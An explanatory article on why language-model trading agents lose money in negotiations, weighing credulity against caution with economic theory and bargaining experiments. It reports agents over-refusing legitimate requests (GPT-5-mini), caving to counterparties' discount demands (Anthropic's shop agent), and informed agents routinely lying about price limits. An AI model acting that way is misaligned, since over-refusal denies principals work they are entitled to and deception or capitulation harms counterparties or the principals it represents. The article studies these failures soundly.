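# Are Language-Model Agents Exploited in Negotiations and Markets Because They Trust Too Much or Because They Are Too Cautious?

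## Agents that buy and sell, and why they might lose money

A trading agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that buys, sells or haggles for someone. A person turns the model into an agent by giving it a goal, a way to message the other side, tools to act with and sometimes a budget. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, for example, describes a small shop that the AI company ran in its San Francisco office. Anthropic told a copy of its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model had some starting money, a web search tool, an email tool for contacting wholesalers and hiring people to restock the shelves, a chat channel with customers, and control of the checkout prices. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window,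 the limited amount of text a model can work from at one time.

An agent's principal is the person or firm whose money and interests it represents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, point out that most software agents so far have dealt with one human, the user who set the task. A trading agent takes instructions from its principal in one conversation and, in another, talks to a counterparty who may want the opposite. An agent that habitually helps whoever is speaking serves its principal well in the first conversation but can lose the principal money in the second.

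Consumers have only begun to let such agents spend their money. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment service for agents with a security check on every purchase, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), which also cites a survey in which 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without their review. Companies do not yet agree on who pays for an agent's mistakes. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* reports that Best Buy's terms hold the customer responsible, while American Express has introduced protection against some charges that result from agents' errors.

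Shopping agents make mistakes often enough to matter. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, fifteen trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. NDTV Profit reports that in more than half of the failed trips, the agent bought something that did not match the customer's request. Wahba attributes many of the wrong purchases to misread preferences and to questions the agents never asked, such as whether a television would work for gaming. Both kinds of error can happen when no one is trying to cheat the agent.

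### What counts as a loss

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a bag of rice to show how a sale can benefit both sides. A buyer can get a kilogram on the open market for $2.00, and a seller can sell one there for $1.00. These are their reservation prices, the highest price the buyer will pay and the lowest the seller will accept. At any price in between, both do better than they would on the market. The $1.00 gap is the surplus, which the deal divides between them. At $1.50 each gains fifty cents, an even split that game theorists call the Nash bargaining solution for this case.

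When a buyer with reservation price *b* and a seller with reservation price *s* agree on a price *p*, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the buyer's share of the surplus as (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's as (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). If *b* is $2 and *s* is $1, a buyer who pays $1.80 keeps a fifth of the surplus. At $2.20 the buyer's share is −0.2, so an agent that accepts this price makes an outright loss and would have done better to buy on the market.

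A buyer's agent can therefore fail its principal by paying too much or by walking away from a price worth paying. The second failure is easy to overlook because no money changes hands, but it can cost more. Compared with the even split, an agent that pays $1.90 costs its principal forty cents, and an agent that comes home without the rice costs its principal fifty. People seem to face the same two risks. In *The Right Amount of Trust* (2016), Butler, Giuliano and Guiso found that income rises with trust up to a point and then falls. They interpret this to mean that highly trusting people get cheated more often, while overly suspicious people avoid being cheated but miss profitable opportunities.

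The size of an agent's loss depends on the benchmark. The most lenient is the reservation price, the worst price a party would accept, because any deal at least that good counts as no loss. An even split of the gains is stricter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms in a supply chain, uses the outcome that two fully rational bargainers would reach if each revised its beliefs correctly after every offer. Measured against that outcome, an agent may create value, give value to the other side, or destroy it by delaying or by accepting terms worse than no deal.

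An agent is exploited when another party's conduct causes its principal a loss, measured against a stated benchmark. An agent that misreads a label on its own has not been exploited. Lost deals can also count as exploitation. A stallholder who makes a buyer doubt the cheaper rice next door, and so sells her his own at $2.00, has exploited her suspicion, just as another seller might exploit her trust.

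### Six explanations

Credulity is giving an unverified claim more weight than the speaker's reliability warrants. Suppose a shopper asks for a better price on rice, the stallholder says it cost him $1.80 wholesale, and she pays $1.90 because that seems fair, when it actually cost him 90 cents. If he has told the truth for twenty years and lies only this once, she is unlucky rather than credulous, but an observer who saw only this sale could not tell which. Evidence of credulity has to come from many sales, or from a setting in which the speaker's reliability is known.

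Caution means accepting a lower average gain to avoid outcomes whose probabilities are unknown. Suppose a shopper sees a bag of rice for $1.20 at a stall that is new to her. She doesn't know how likely the bag is to be underweight, so she buys the $2.00 bag at the supermarket. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In one standard model of it, the maxmin rule, people compare options by their average payoff under the least favorable probabilities they consider possible, and choose the one that does best.

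These are the two explanations that the evidence most often has to decide between, but four others can produce the same bad deals.

Compliance is granting a request because someone made it, whether or not the agent believes any claim that came with it. A baker who takes a dollar off for anyone who asks is compliant. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) attributes an "agreeableness bias" to standard language models, which give up surplus to close as many deals as possible. Anthropic's shop agent let customers talk it into discounts, and the company has speculated that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree. Li and Shi's scheme includes a related failure, capitulation, in which the agent drops its principal's position under pressure. In their example, an agent selling a car for an owner who wants at least $12,000 accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens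 to walk away.

Poor bargaining skill is the simplest rival explanation. A buyer who answers an asking price of $20 with an offer of $25 has not been deceived. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that GPT-4, a model now several generations old, made this error. When the buyer's valuation was about ten times the seller's cost, the model countered above the seller's opening price in 41% of cases, four times as often as an ordinary buyer did. The paper suggests the cause was a fixed idea that negotiators must meet in the middle. Relative skill also matters. In the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), users with less capable agents lost significant sums to stronger agents.

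An agent with shallow search stops looking too soon, like a traveller who books the first hotel on the list although a better room costs less on the next page. Several failures in Visa's trial look like shallow search or a failure to ask.

An agent can lose track of its instructions during a long negotiation. Suppose it was told to pay no more than $1.60 for rice. That limit may have dropped out of the context window, or it may still be there but no longer affect the model's answers.

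### One discount, several causes

Suppose a shop's agent offers a lamp for $10. The lamp cost the shop $7. A customer falsely claims that the manager promised her 20% off, and the agent sells her the lamp for $8. The shop has lost $2 against the full price, and the sales record is consistent with every explanation above. The agent may have trusted her story too much, or perhaps it would have cut the price for anyone who asked. It may have been cautious and taken a sure $1 profit rather than risk losing the customer. It may have lacked the skill to offer 5% instead, or it may never have looked up what other shops charge for the lamp. It may also have lost track of the owner's rule against discounts, which could have been 200 messages back.

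The kind of loss doesn't identify the cause either. An agent can get a bad price because it is too cautious, as may have happened here, or miss a good deal because it is too trusting. For example, a buyer who believes a seller's false claim that he cannot go below $2.10 will not buy the rice.

An experimenter can investigate why an agent gave a discount by rerunning the sale with one thing changed. If the customer asks for 20% off without any story and still gets it, the lie wasn't needed to get the discount. If she says she will buy at $10 regardless and the agent still cuts the price, fear of losing the sale cannot be the reason.

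It is easiest to establish whether anyone made a false claim, provided that somebody knows the truth. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave a second language model both sides' real reservation prices and had it rate the informed bargainer's honesty from 0 to 4. It rated the uninformed bargainer's credulity separately, so that a lie the bargainer didn't believe would not count as a successful deception.

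Belief is harder to observe. The researchers describe words such as "credulity" and "believing" as metaphors when applied to a model, and their rating reflects what an agent wrote and did. An agent that granted requests without weighing any claim might well get the same rating as a gullible one. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses a more direct method, asking a model for its opinion before a persuasive conversation and again as the conversation proceeds. However, the opinion a model states may not determine what it then pays. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) instead sets the belief by instruction, telling the model that it believes a claim, disbelieves it, or has no view, and then giving it a task. But the first two instructions also tell the model to act consistently with the belief or disbelief, so any change in its behavior could be obedience.

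When an agent loses money because it believed a claim, the explanation depends partly on whether it could have checked that claim. If one search would have turned up the shop's list of promotions, the loss reflects poor search as much as misplaced trust. An agent usually can't look up the other side's private costs, so it has to judge claims about them by the speaker's reliability and incentives.

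Finally, the agent may have refused a profitable trade. Records of completed sales omit refused trades, and outside the laboratory it is rarely possible to tell whether one would have been profitable, because that requires knowing both sides' reservation prices. But if missed trades are ignored, an agent that rejects every offer looks perfectly safe.

| Explanation | False claim | Belief in the claim | Chance to check | Profitable trades refused |
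|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulity | Necessary for the loss | Necessary | Often absent; unused if present | Only where the lie makes the trade look bad |
| Caution | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | The agent may check and still hold back | Frequent, above all where the odds are unknown |
| Compliance | Unnecessary; a bare request is enough | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Rare |
| Poor bargaining skill | Unnecessary | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Occasional, through clumsy offers |
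| Shallow search | Unnecessary | Irrelevant | Present and unused | Frequent, because the agent never finds them |
| Lost context | Unnecessary | Irrelevant | The fact was in the agent's own instructions or notes | Depends on what dropped out |

The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. Telling an agent to distrust the other side should help if it believes too much. The same instruction should make an overcautious agent refuse more good trades, and it would not help an agent that stops at the first page of results.

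Li and Shi tested something close to this on thirteen models, with a prompt that describes the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger whose credentials and urgency are negotiating tactics. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of tasks in which the agent failed its principal fell from 25% to 12%. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was already refusing too much, it rose from 44% to 76%. Each figure comes from a single run. The prompt made no significant difference across the nine models that had behaved well from the start, so the Qwen result may be partly due to chance. The evidence that the prompt made the three models that refused too much worse is statistically stronger. However, most of their refusals were of legitimate requests, some from their own principals, which is related to but different from turning down a good price.

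## What theory predicts for a trusting agent and for a cautious one

Suppose half the items in a market are good and worth 100 to a buyer, and the other half are bad and worth 40. Each seller knows which kind he has, but the buyer cannot check before paying. Some sellers are honest, and the rest call every item good. How much should an agent pay for an item that its seller calls good?

The average value of an item described as "good" depends on the share of honest sellers. In a market with 100 good items worth 100 each and 100 bad items worth 40 each, if 90% of sellers are honest, 10 bad items are also described as good, and the average is 94.5. If only 20% are honest, 80 bad items are described as good, and the average falls to 73.3. For an honest share *h*, the average is 40 + 60/(2 − *h*).

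A trusting agent estimates that 90% of sellers are honest and will pay up to 94.5. If only 20% are, it can overpay by about 21. Its arithmetic is correct, and its only error is the 90% estimate. The same agent would not be credulous in a market where 90% of sellers are honest.

A cautious agent considers a range of honest shares. Suppose it allows any share from 0 to 90% and follows the maxmin rule, judging each option by its average under the least favorable share. When it is buying an item, the least favorable share is zero. All 200 items are then in the "good" pile, and the agent values one at 70, the same amount it would have offered if the seller had said nothing. If the true share is 20%, it refuses prices between 70 and 73.3, at which buying would have left its principal slightly better off.

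A seller can also offer the cautious agent a warranty that pays 60 if the item turns out to be bad. The agent will pay up to 30 for it, because in its worst case half the items are bad. If 20% of sellers are honest, the warranty costs the seller 26.7 on average, so he can make a profit of up to 3.3. The trusting agent expects only 10 bad items in 110 and would pay at most 5.5 for the same warranty. No seller could profitably offer it one at that price, even though the trusting agent needs a warranty most.

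### Which mistake costs more

If the true honest share is 90%, the trusting agent is right, and the cautious one turns down every price between 70 and 94.5, so it can forgo up to 24.5 on a trade. The table gives the largest possible loss for each agent as the market becomes more honest.

| True share of honest sellers | Average value of a "good" item | Most the trusting agent can overpay | Most the cautious agent can forgo |
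|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0 | 24.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 73.3 | 21.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 86.2 | 8.4 | 16.2 |
| 90% | 94.5 | 0 | 24.5 |

The two losses are equal when about 58% of sellers are honest. Trust can be the more expensive mistake when the share is lower, and caution when it is higher. An agent that knows only that the share is between 0 and 90% could set its limit at 82.3, halfway between the limits suited to those two shares. It would then never overpay or forgo more than 12.3. Decision theorists call this approach minimax regret.

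These are upper limits, and the actual loss depends on the price. If a seller in the honest market would accept 50 and learns that the agent will not pay more than 70, he may sell at 70. The agent's caution then works as a tough bargaining position and keeps 24.5 for its principal. Caution prevents the trade only when the seller's reservation price is above 70, or when he wrongly believes the agent is bluffing.

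The trusting agent can also lose money outright. The cautious agent cannot lose money on average if it starts with only cash and the true honest share lies within the range it allows, because it accepts only purchases that would at least break even at the worst average in that range. Its losses come from refusing trades and from paying to remove uncertainty about things it already owns. If it pays its limit for both the item and the warranty, it has spent 100 on a certain 100, so its principal neither gains nor loses. Judged by the reservation price, this agent has not been exploited, but judged by an even split of the surplus, it has.

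### How much an unverified claim should count

In the example, some sellers tell the truth because they are honest. Economists have also asked how much a listener can learn when every speaker says whatever suits him. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In the model's equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

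Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer wants to order an amount equal to the quality. The seller wants it to order 0.1 more than that. If the buyer took precise claims at face value, a seller with quality 0.5 would claim 0.6, and the buyer would order too much. A buyer that expects this will ignore the precise figure, but a rough report can still inform it. Say the seller calls anything below 0.3 "low" and anything above it "high", and the buyer responds by ordering 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A seller with quality of exactly 0.3 wants an order of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so either word suits him equally well. Sellers below 0.3 do best by saying "low", and sellers above it do best by saying "high". If the seller wanted the buyer to order at least 0.25 too much, there would be no such dividing line and his words would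 carry no information.

This result holds only if the buyer knows how the seller's interests differ from its own and discounts the seller's claims accordingly, which a trusting agent fails to do.

According to a game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), when both sides want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talk is no more informative than babbling. Haggling falls between these extremes. Once two parties are sure to trade, each extra dollar on the price moves from one to the other, so a seller's claim that he can't go below $2.10 should count for very little. But both prefer a reasonable deal to none, so they have some reason to tell each other whether a deal is possible.

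The prediction changes when the listener can check the speaker's claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which a speaker can lie freely with models in which the speaker can withhold information but not lie, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. If each good item in the example came with a certificate that nobody could forge, sellers of good items would show it, and an agent could safely assume that an item without one was bad. It would then no longer matter what share of sellers were honest or whether the agent was trusting or cautious.

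A warranty can serve the same purpose if the seller includes it in the price. Suppose he asks 90 for the item with a warranty that pays the buyer 60 if it is bad. If the item is good, he keeps the 90. If it is bad, he nets only 30, so he would do better to describe it truthfully and sell it for close to the 40 it is worth to the buyer. The cautious agent gains 10 either way, so it accepts, although it would have refused the same item at 90 without the warranty.

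### The assumptions behind the maxmin rule

The maxmin rule follows from a few conditions on how someone chooses, although it may look like plain pessimism. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out these conditions and proves that anyone who meets them chooses as if they had a set *C* of possible probabilities and a utility *u* for each outcome. Such a person prefers option *f* to option *g* when the lowest average utility of *f* across the probabilities in *C* is higher than that of *g*.

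The usual conditions are that the agent can compare any two options, does so consistently, and prefers an option that is at least as good in every case. The two conditions that matter here, uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence, concern mixtures of options. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a contract that pays 60 if most sellers are honest and another that pays 60 if most are dishonest. Half of each pays 30 either way, and an uncertainty-averse agent likes this at least as much as either contract alone because it removes the uncertainty. Certainty-independence means that mixing the same sure amount into two options never reverses the choice between them. Expected utility theory applies this requirement to any third option, sure or not, which rules out a preference for hedging.

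In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set *C* describes how the person chooses. It is not derived from evidence, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is reasonable. In the example, the cautious agent refuses good trades largely because its range runs from 0 to 90%. If it learned from past sales that at least 20% of sellers are honest, its worst case would rise to 73.3 and it would stop refusing good trades in that market, with no change to its rule. An agent can therefore be overcautious because it weighs the worst case too heavily or because it considers a worst case that the evidence has already ruled out.

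Strict maxmin also describes most people poorly. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyzed how 154 people divided money among three securities, one of which paid off with a known probability. They tested a more flexible model that puts some weight on the worst case and the rest on the best. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was typically just above one half, which in that experiment means only mild caution. This model was the better fit for about 43% of the subjects, and a model with ordinary single probabilities was the better fit for about 45%. An agent that put 0.55 weight on its worst case and 0.45 on its best would value the "good" item at about 81, close to the regret-minimizing limit.

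In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested a variation on the standard urn bet, and 18 of their 27 subjects chose cautious-looking plans. Maxmin and similar models rule those plans out because another plan had a better chance of winning whatever the urn contained. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some behavior that looks like ambiguity aversion is something else. Language models may also choose in ways that resemble maxmin without following it, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model follows maxmin.

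### Profiting from a cautious buyer

In the examples so far, except for the warranty, no one planned the cautious agent's losses. But a seller who knows that a buyer is ambiguity averse can design the whole sale to exploit that aversion.

In *Optimal auctions with ambiguity*, Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006) study a seller who has one estimate of how much bidders are likely to value an item, and bidders who consider a wider range of estimates and judge every bid by the worst of them. The seller can replace a bidder's uncertain payoff with a fixed one equal to its worst-case average. The bidder considers itself no worse off, and the seller expects to gain the difference between what the uncertain payoff would have averaged under his own estimate and the fixed amount. Bose and colleagues prove that when bidders face more ambiguity than the seller, at least one of the seller's best auctions fully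 insures the bidders in this way.

In one version, the highest bidder above a reserve price wins and pays its bid, and everyone who bid above the reserve receives a gift, win or lose. Bidding one's true valuation is then the best strategy, and a bidder ends up equally well off whether it wins or loses. The size of the gift depends on how much ambiguity the bidders face. Suppose two bidders have valuations equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and each gives the seller's estimate a weight of 1 − *ε* and leaves a weight of *ε* for any other possibility. Putting these numbers into the formulas of Bose and colleagues gives the seller an average revenue of 41.7 when *ε* is zero, 51.9 when it is one half, and 66.7 when it is one. A bidder with a valuation of 80 keeps 19.5 on average in the first case, 13.2 in the second and nothing in the third. A bidder with a valuation of 60 keeps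 5.5 in the first case, slightly more in the second (6.2) because the reserve price is lower, and nothing in the third.

The theorem assumes that the seller is better informed than the bidders, that everyone knows how everyone else chooses, and that both sides are neutral towards ordinary risk. If the seller is ambiguity averse, one of the best auctions insures him instead. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that sellers rarely use auctions like theirs and call the mismatch a puzzle, so their result shows what a well-informed seller could do and does not predict what sellers will do.

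A seller without such an advantage can create one. Bose and Renou (2014), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, study someone who sets the rules of a transaction and adds deliberately vague messages before it. Their method can be applied to the item worth 100 or 40. Half the items are good, and before any messages the cautious agent will pay 70. Suppose a machine then tests the item and attaches a blue or red tag. Under one code blue means good and red means bad, and under another the meanings are reversed. The seller doesn't reveal which code the machine uses, and the agent has no probability for either.

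Whether the tag is blue or red, the item is certainly good under one code and certainly bad under the other. The agent's worst case is now that the item is certainly bad, so its valuation drops from 70 to 40 although it has learned nothing useful. If it has already paid 70, it will sell the item back for 45 and lose 25 for certain. If it keeps the item, it will pay up to 60 for a warranty that costs the seller 30 on average. An agent that gave the two codes equal odds would ignore the tag and still value the item at 70.

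The trick works only on an agent that updates each of its possible probabilities separately and then chooses afresh. A plan to keep the item whatever the tag's color has a worst-case average of 70 when judged before the tag appears, so an agent that commits to this plan cannot be talked out of it. In the 2011 working-paper version, Bose and Renou state that their mechanisms achieve more than ordinary ones only if the participants' preferences change over time in some such way. They also discuss other rules for updating beliefs that would remove the reversal. A limit that the principal sets in advance and the agent does not reconsider would also remove it.

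In the economic application, a seller faces two buyers, each of whom privately places either a high or a low value on the goods. Ordinarily a high-value buyer can pretend to be a low-value one and pay less, so the seller has to leave it some of the surplus. After the vague messages, the high-value buyer can't rule out that the other buyer is certain to be high-value too, in which case the seller would give all the goods to the other buyer and pretending would gain it nothing. A buyer that judges by the worst case therefore does no better by lying than by telling the truth, so it reports honestly and pays its full valuation. The seller takes the entire surplus, which is impossible with buyers who use ordinary probabilities.

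The seller can also be vague about the terms of the sale. *The design of ambiguous mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017) shows that a seller can raise his profit by committing to a selling procedure and hiding some of its features from an ambiguity-averse buyer. For example, a shop might want to charge keen customers 100 and casual ones 50. It sells the item outright for 100 and also offers a "saver" option, which either delivers the item for 50 or delivers nothing and charges nothing. The shop has already chosen between these two versions but doesn't tell customers which it chose. A casual customer who values the item at 50 breaks even either way. A keen customer who values it at 100 might gain 50 from the saver option, but in the worst case gains nothing, and so has no reason to prefer it to paying full price. The shop has in fact chosen the version that always delivers. This works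 only if customers believe the shop might have chosen the other version, which would earn it nothing from those who take the saver option.

Theorists have also studied when vagueness helps someone who wants to influence another person's decision without selling them anything. In these models the persuader commits to a test whose result the other person will see. A drug company that wants doctors to avoid a cheaper generic, for example, might commission a study of the generic and leave it unclear how the study was done. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, find that in the persuader's best vague strategy, the possible tests must together amount to a single test whose recommendations the listener would willingly follow. A persuader can therefore use vagueness to manipulate an ambiguity-averse listener, but there are limits on what it can get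 the listener to do.

### Delay, and the case where caution helps

Caution can also make an agent settle too early. Suppose an agent values an item at 100, and the seller starts high and lowers his price by 1 each round until the agent accepts. The agent can't estimate the odds that the seller will walk away before the next round, but it always allows for a 10% chance. At a price of 92, buying gains 8, and waiting for 91 gains 9 with a probability of 0.9, or 8.1 on average, so the agent waits. At 91, buying and waiting both gain 9 on average, so the agent has no reason to wait. If the price falls by only 0.1 each round, the agent buys at 99.1. Even if the seller never intended to leave, he earns more by using smaller steps, because the agent allows for the same 10% risk each round while it has less to gain from waiting.

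These sales do go through, so caution does not always mean missed trades, although it did in the market with honest and dishonest sellers. A theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite shows that, without ambiguity, two parties with private valuations often cannot be sure of trading whenever a trade would benefit both. Bose and Mutuswami (2012), in *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, add a small amount of ambiguity to the same setting and design a mechanism that comes close to ensuring that all such trades happen. In *Mechanism design with maxmin agents* (2016), a buyer and a seller both assume the worst about how the other gets its information, and whether fully efficient trade is possible depends on the average cost and the average value. Ambiguity also lowers the reserve price in the auction of Bose and colleagues, so fewer bidders are shut out. In the numerical example, the reserve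 price falls from 50 to 33.3 when *ε* rises from zero to one half.

A cautious agent can therefore lose in two ways. When sellers post ordinary prices, it walks away from good trades, and the surplus from those trades is lost. When sellers know it is cautious and tailor their terms to it, it trades more often but keeps less of the surplus. A seller can rarely be sure how a human customer chooses, but anyone who can run the same language model as the agent can test how it responds to a vague offer before negotiating with it.

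The table shows how the two agents should behave in four situations that an experimenter can create. The predictions assume that the agent does not know how honest its counterparties are and that the counterparties choose the terms.

| Situation | Trusting agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| An unverified claim of quality | Raises its offer, and overpays if sellers are less honest than it assumes | Hardly changes its offer, and misses trades if sellers are more honest than its worst case |
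| A vague offer | Fills the gap with a single estimate, often the one the seller suggests | Assumes the worst version, then refuses or gives up surplus for clear terms |
| A separately priced warranty | Declines even a fair price, because it expects few bad items | Pays more than the warranty costs the seller |
| A delay with unknown odds of losing the deal | Waits for a better price, unless it believes a claim that someone else is about to buy | Settles early at a worse price |

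## Bargaining experiments in which one side lies about its price

A language model that believes a seller's unverified claim about his lowest price might overpay, even though such a claim should count for very little once a deal is certain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this by having pairs of agents haggle over groceries, with one agent shown the other's reservation price. They recorded who lied, who seemed to believe the lies and who got the better deal.

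### Six rounds over a bag of rice

A negotiation lasts up to six rounds. In each round the buyer and the seller send a price and a short message at the same time, so neither can react to the other until the next round. As soon as the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. For example, a bid of $2.45 and an ask of $2.42 give a price of $2.435. If six rounds pass without a deal, both agents gain nothing. Agents lose nothing by taking longer to agree, as long as they trade by the sixth round, whereas delay can destroy value in supply-chain bargaining.

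For each item, the researchers took a price range and drew the seller's reservation price at random from the lower half and the buyer's from the upper half. For rice, the lowest price the seller will accept is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the highest price the buyer will pay is between $2.10 and $3.00. There is always a price acceptable to both, so walking away is always a mistake.

The experiment has four information conditions. Either both agents know both limits, each knows only its own limit and the other's range, or one agent (the buyer or the seller) knows both limits while the other knows only the range. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side can take most of the surplus. For example, a seller that knows the buyer can pay $2.55 could ask for $2.54 in every round and wait, because the buyer gains a cent by agreeing and nothing by refusing.

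Five models negotiated against copies of themselves (self-play): Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model played 320 negotiations, eight for each of ten items in each condition. The items were staples such as bread, salt and bottled water, and no buyer's limit was above $5. The researchers had GPT-4.1 generate 4,561 scenarios with prices up to about $10,000 but tested the five models on only these ten, so it is still unknown whether the models bargain the same way when thousands of dollars are at stake.

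### How much the agents lied and believed

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 rated honesty and credulity in every negotiation with at least one uninformed agent. It saw the agents' messages but not the private notes they wrote before each one. For honesty, an agent scored 0 out of 4 for lying outright about its limit, 1 for misleading without technically lying, and 2 for keeping quiet about information that would hurt it. Informed agents' average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26 across the five models and both roles, so misleading the other side was normal.

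A credulity score of 2 means the agent weighs claims critically and tends to question those it can't verify, and a score of 3 means it tends to trust the other side and doesn't push back. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 when they faced an informed one. When neither side knew the other's limit, the averages were lower, between 1.44 and 2.05, and only the Qwen seller averaged above 2.

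The scale mixes trust with generosity, so the higher scores don't necessarily indicate mild credulity. An agent gets a 4 for being very trusting and helpful even against its own interest, and a 1 for being distrustful and ruthless.

The gap between the conditions is also hard to interpret. Uninformed buyers scored 0.6 to 0.9 higher when the seller was informed, even though their instructions were almost the same in both conditions. The buyer is always told the seller's range and, if the seller is also uninformed, that the seller has only a range to go on. Perhaps informed sellers gave buyers less to argue about, or perhaps the judge was influenced by its own instructions, which stress that one side has more information. The researchers report no comparison with human raters, and the judge is also one of the five models being tested.

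One of the paper's examples shows that a seller can score high for credulity and still keep more than half of the surplus. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent was selling a six-pack of water with a minimum price of $3.03. The buyer knew this minimum, could pay up to $4.88, and wrote that most stores sold the item for well under $4. The seller dropped from $4.75 to $4.10 in three rounds, and the judge gave it a 3 for credulity. At $4.10 it kept $1.07 of the $1.85 surplus, or 58%.

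### The uninformed side came out ahead

The water seller and the average uninformed agent both did better than an even split. In the table, both sides are copies of the same model, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's credulity | Uninformed buyer's share of surplus | Uninformed seller's credulity | Uninformed seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
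| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

In all ten cases, the agent that knew less won more than half of the surplus, the opposite of the textbook prediction. When both sides knew both limits, they split the surplus almost evenly, with buyers getting between 50% and 56%. Higher credulity scores were not associated with lower shares. Sonnet's buyers were the most credulous in their column and did best, while Opus's were among the least credulous and did almost as well.

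Miceli-Barone and colleagues contradict themselves about what happened to the price. In discussing the credulity scores, they write that deceptive informed agents and credulous uninformed ones together explain the price shifts, because the uninformed side makes concessions that hurt it. Their surplus figures show the opposite. In the conclusion, they write that the informed side's misrepresentations were not credible enough to move the price. This second explanation fits the tables, and it means that credulity did not cause an overall loss in this experiment.

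Caution did not prevent many trades either. Between 97.5% and 100% of the negotiations ended in a deal, on average after two to five of the six rounds. The informed agents may have cautiously settled for less than they could have won to avoid losing the sale, although they knew for certain that a deal was possible and usually had rounds to spare.

Because each model bargains against itself, its average share over both roles is bound to be about half. So the experiment also can't show which model bargains best, or how an uninformed agent would do against an opponent that bargains harder than it does.

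### Do opening offers explain it?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues prefer to explain this by anchoring, in which an opening number pulls later offers towards it. They argue that the uninformed side opens with an ambitious number and the informed side gives way to it. They did not vary the opening offers or report them for each condition, so their averages can't confirm this.

A simple rule shows how it could work. Suppose each agent opens with the best price that, as far as it knows, the other might accept, and both then concede at the same speed until they meet. For rice, suppose both limits are in the middle of their ranges, $1.65 for the seller and $2.55 for the buyer. If neither knows the other's limit, the buyer opens at $1.20 and the seller at $3.00, and they meet at $2.10, an even split. If both know both limits, they open at $1.65 and $2.55 and still meet at $2.10. But if only the seller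 is informed, the buyer still opens at $1.20, while the seller opens at $2.55 because it knows the buyer won't pay more. They meet at about $1.88, and the buyer keeps 75% of the surplus.

The rule predicts the right winner in all ten one-sided cases but overstates the margin, since the actual shares ranged from 58% to 70%. It does not depend on either agent lying or believing the other. The informed agent does worse because it won't ask for a price it knows is impossible, while the uninformed agent asks for one without knowing it is impossible.

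The paper's appendix gives the opening offers and the final price for five negotiations from the main experiment, which allows a rough check.

| Item | Who knew the other's limit | Buyer's and seller's opening offers | Midpoint of the openings | Even split of the surplus | Price agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Neither | $1.50, $3.20 | $2.35 | $1.98 | $2.30 |
| Bananas | Neither | $1.20, $2.10 | $1.65 | $1.60 | $1.55 |
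| Salt | Neither | $0.75, $1.55 | $1.15 | $1.165 | $1.075 |
| Rice | Buyer | $2.30, $2.65 | $2.475 | $2.33 | $2.435 |
| Water | Buyer | $3.50, $4.75 | $4.125 | $3.955 | $4.10 |

In the five examples, the price was on average 6 cents from the midpoint of the opening offers and 14 cents from an even split. Only the bananas sold closer to the even split. The opening offers seem to predict the price fairly well, though five examples are few and the researchers picked most of them for their extreme honesty or credulity scores.

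Settling near the midpoint of the opening prices doesn't establish anchoring, because two agents that concede at the same speed will meet near the midpoint even if neither opening price influences the other agent. The informed agents may also have been trying to be fair. The informed rice buyer knew that the seller would take $2.08, yet it opened at $2.30, 3 cents below an even split. The uninformed seller asked for $2.65, which was 7 cents more than the buyer could pay. An experimenter could separate anchoring from fairness by making the uninformed agent open at a random price. If the informed agent's later offers followed that price, it would be anchored, and if they stayed near the even split, it would be trying to be fair.

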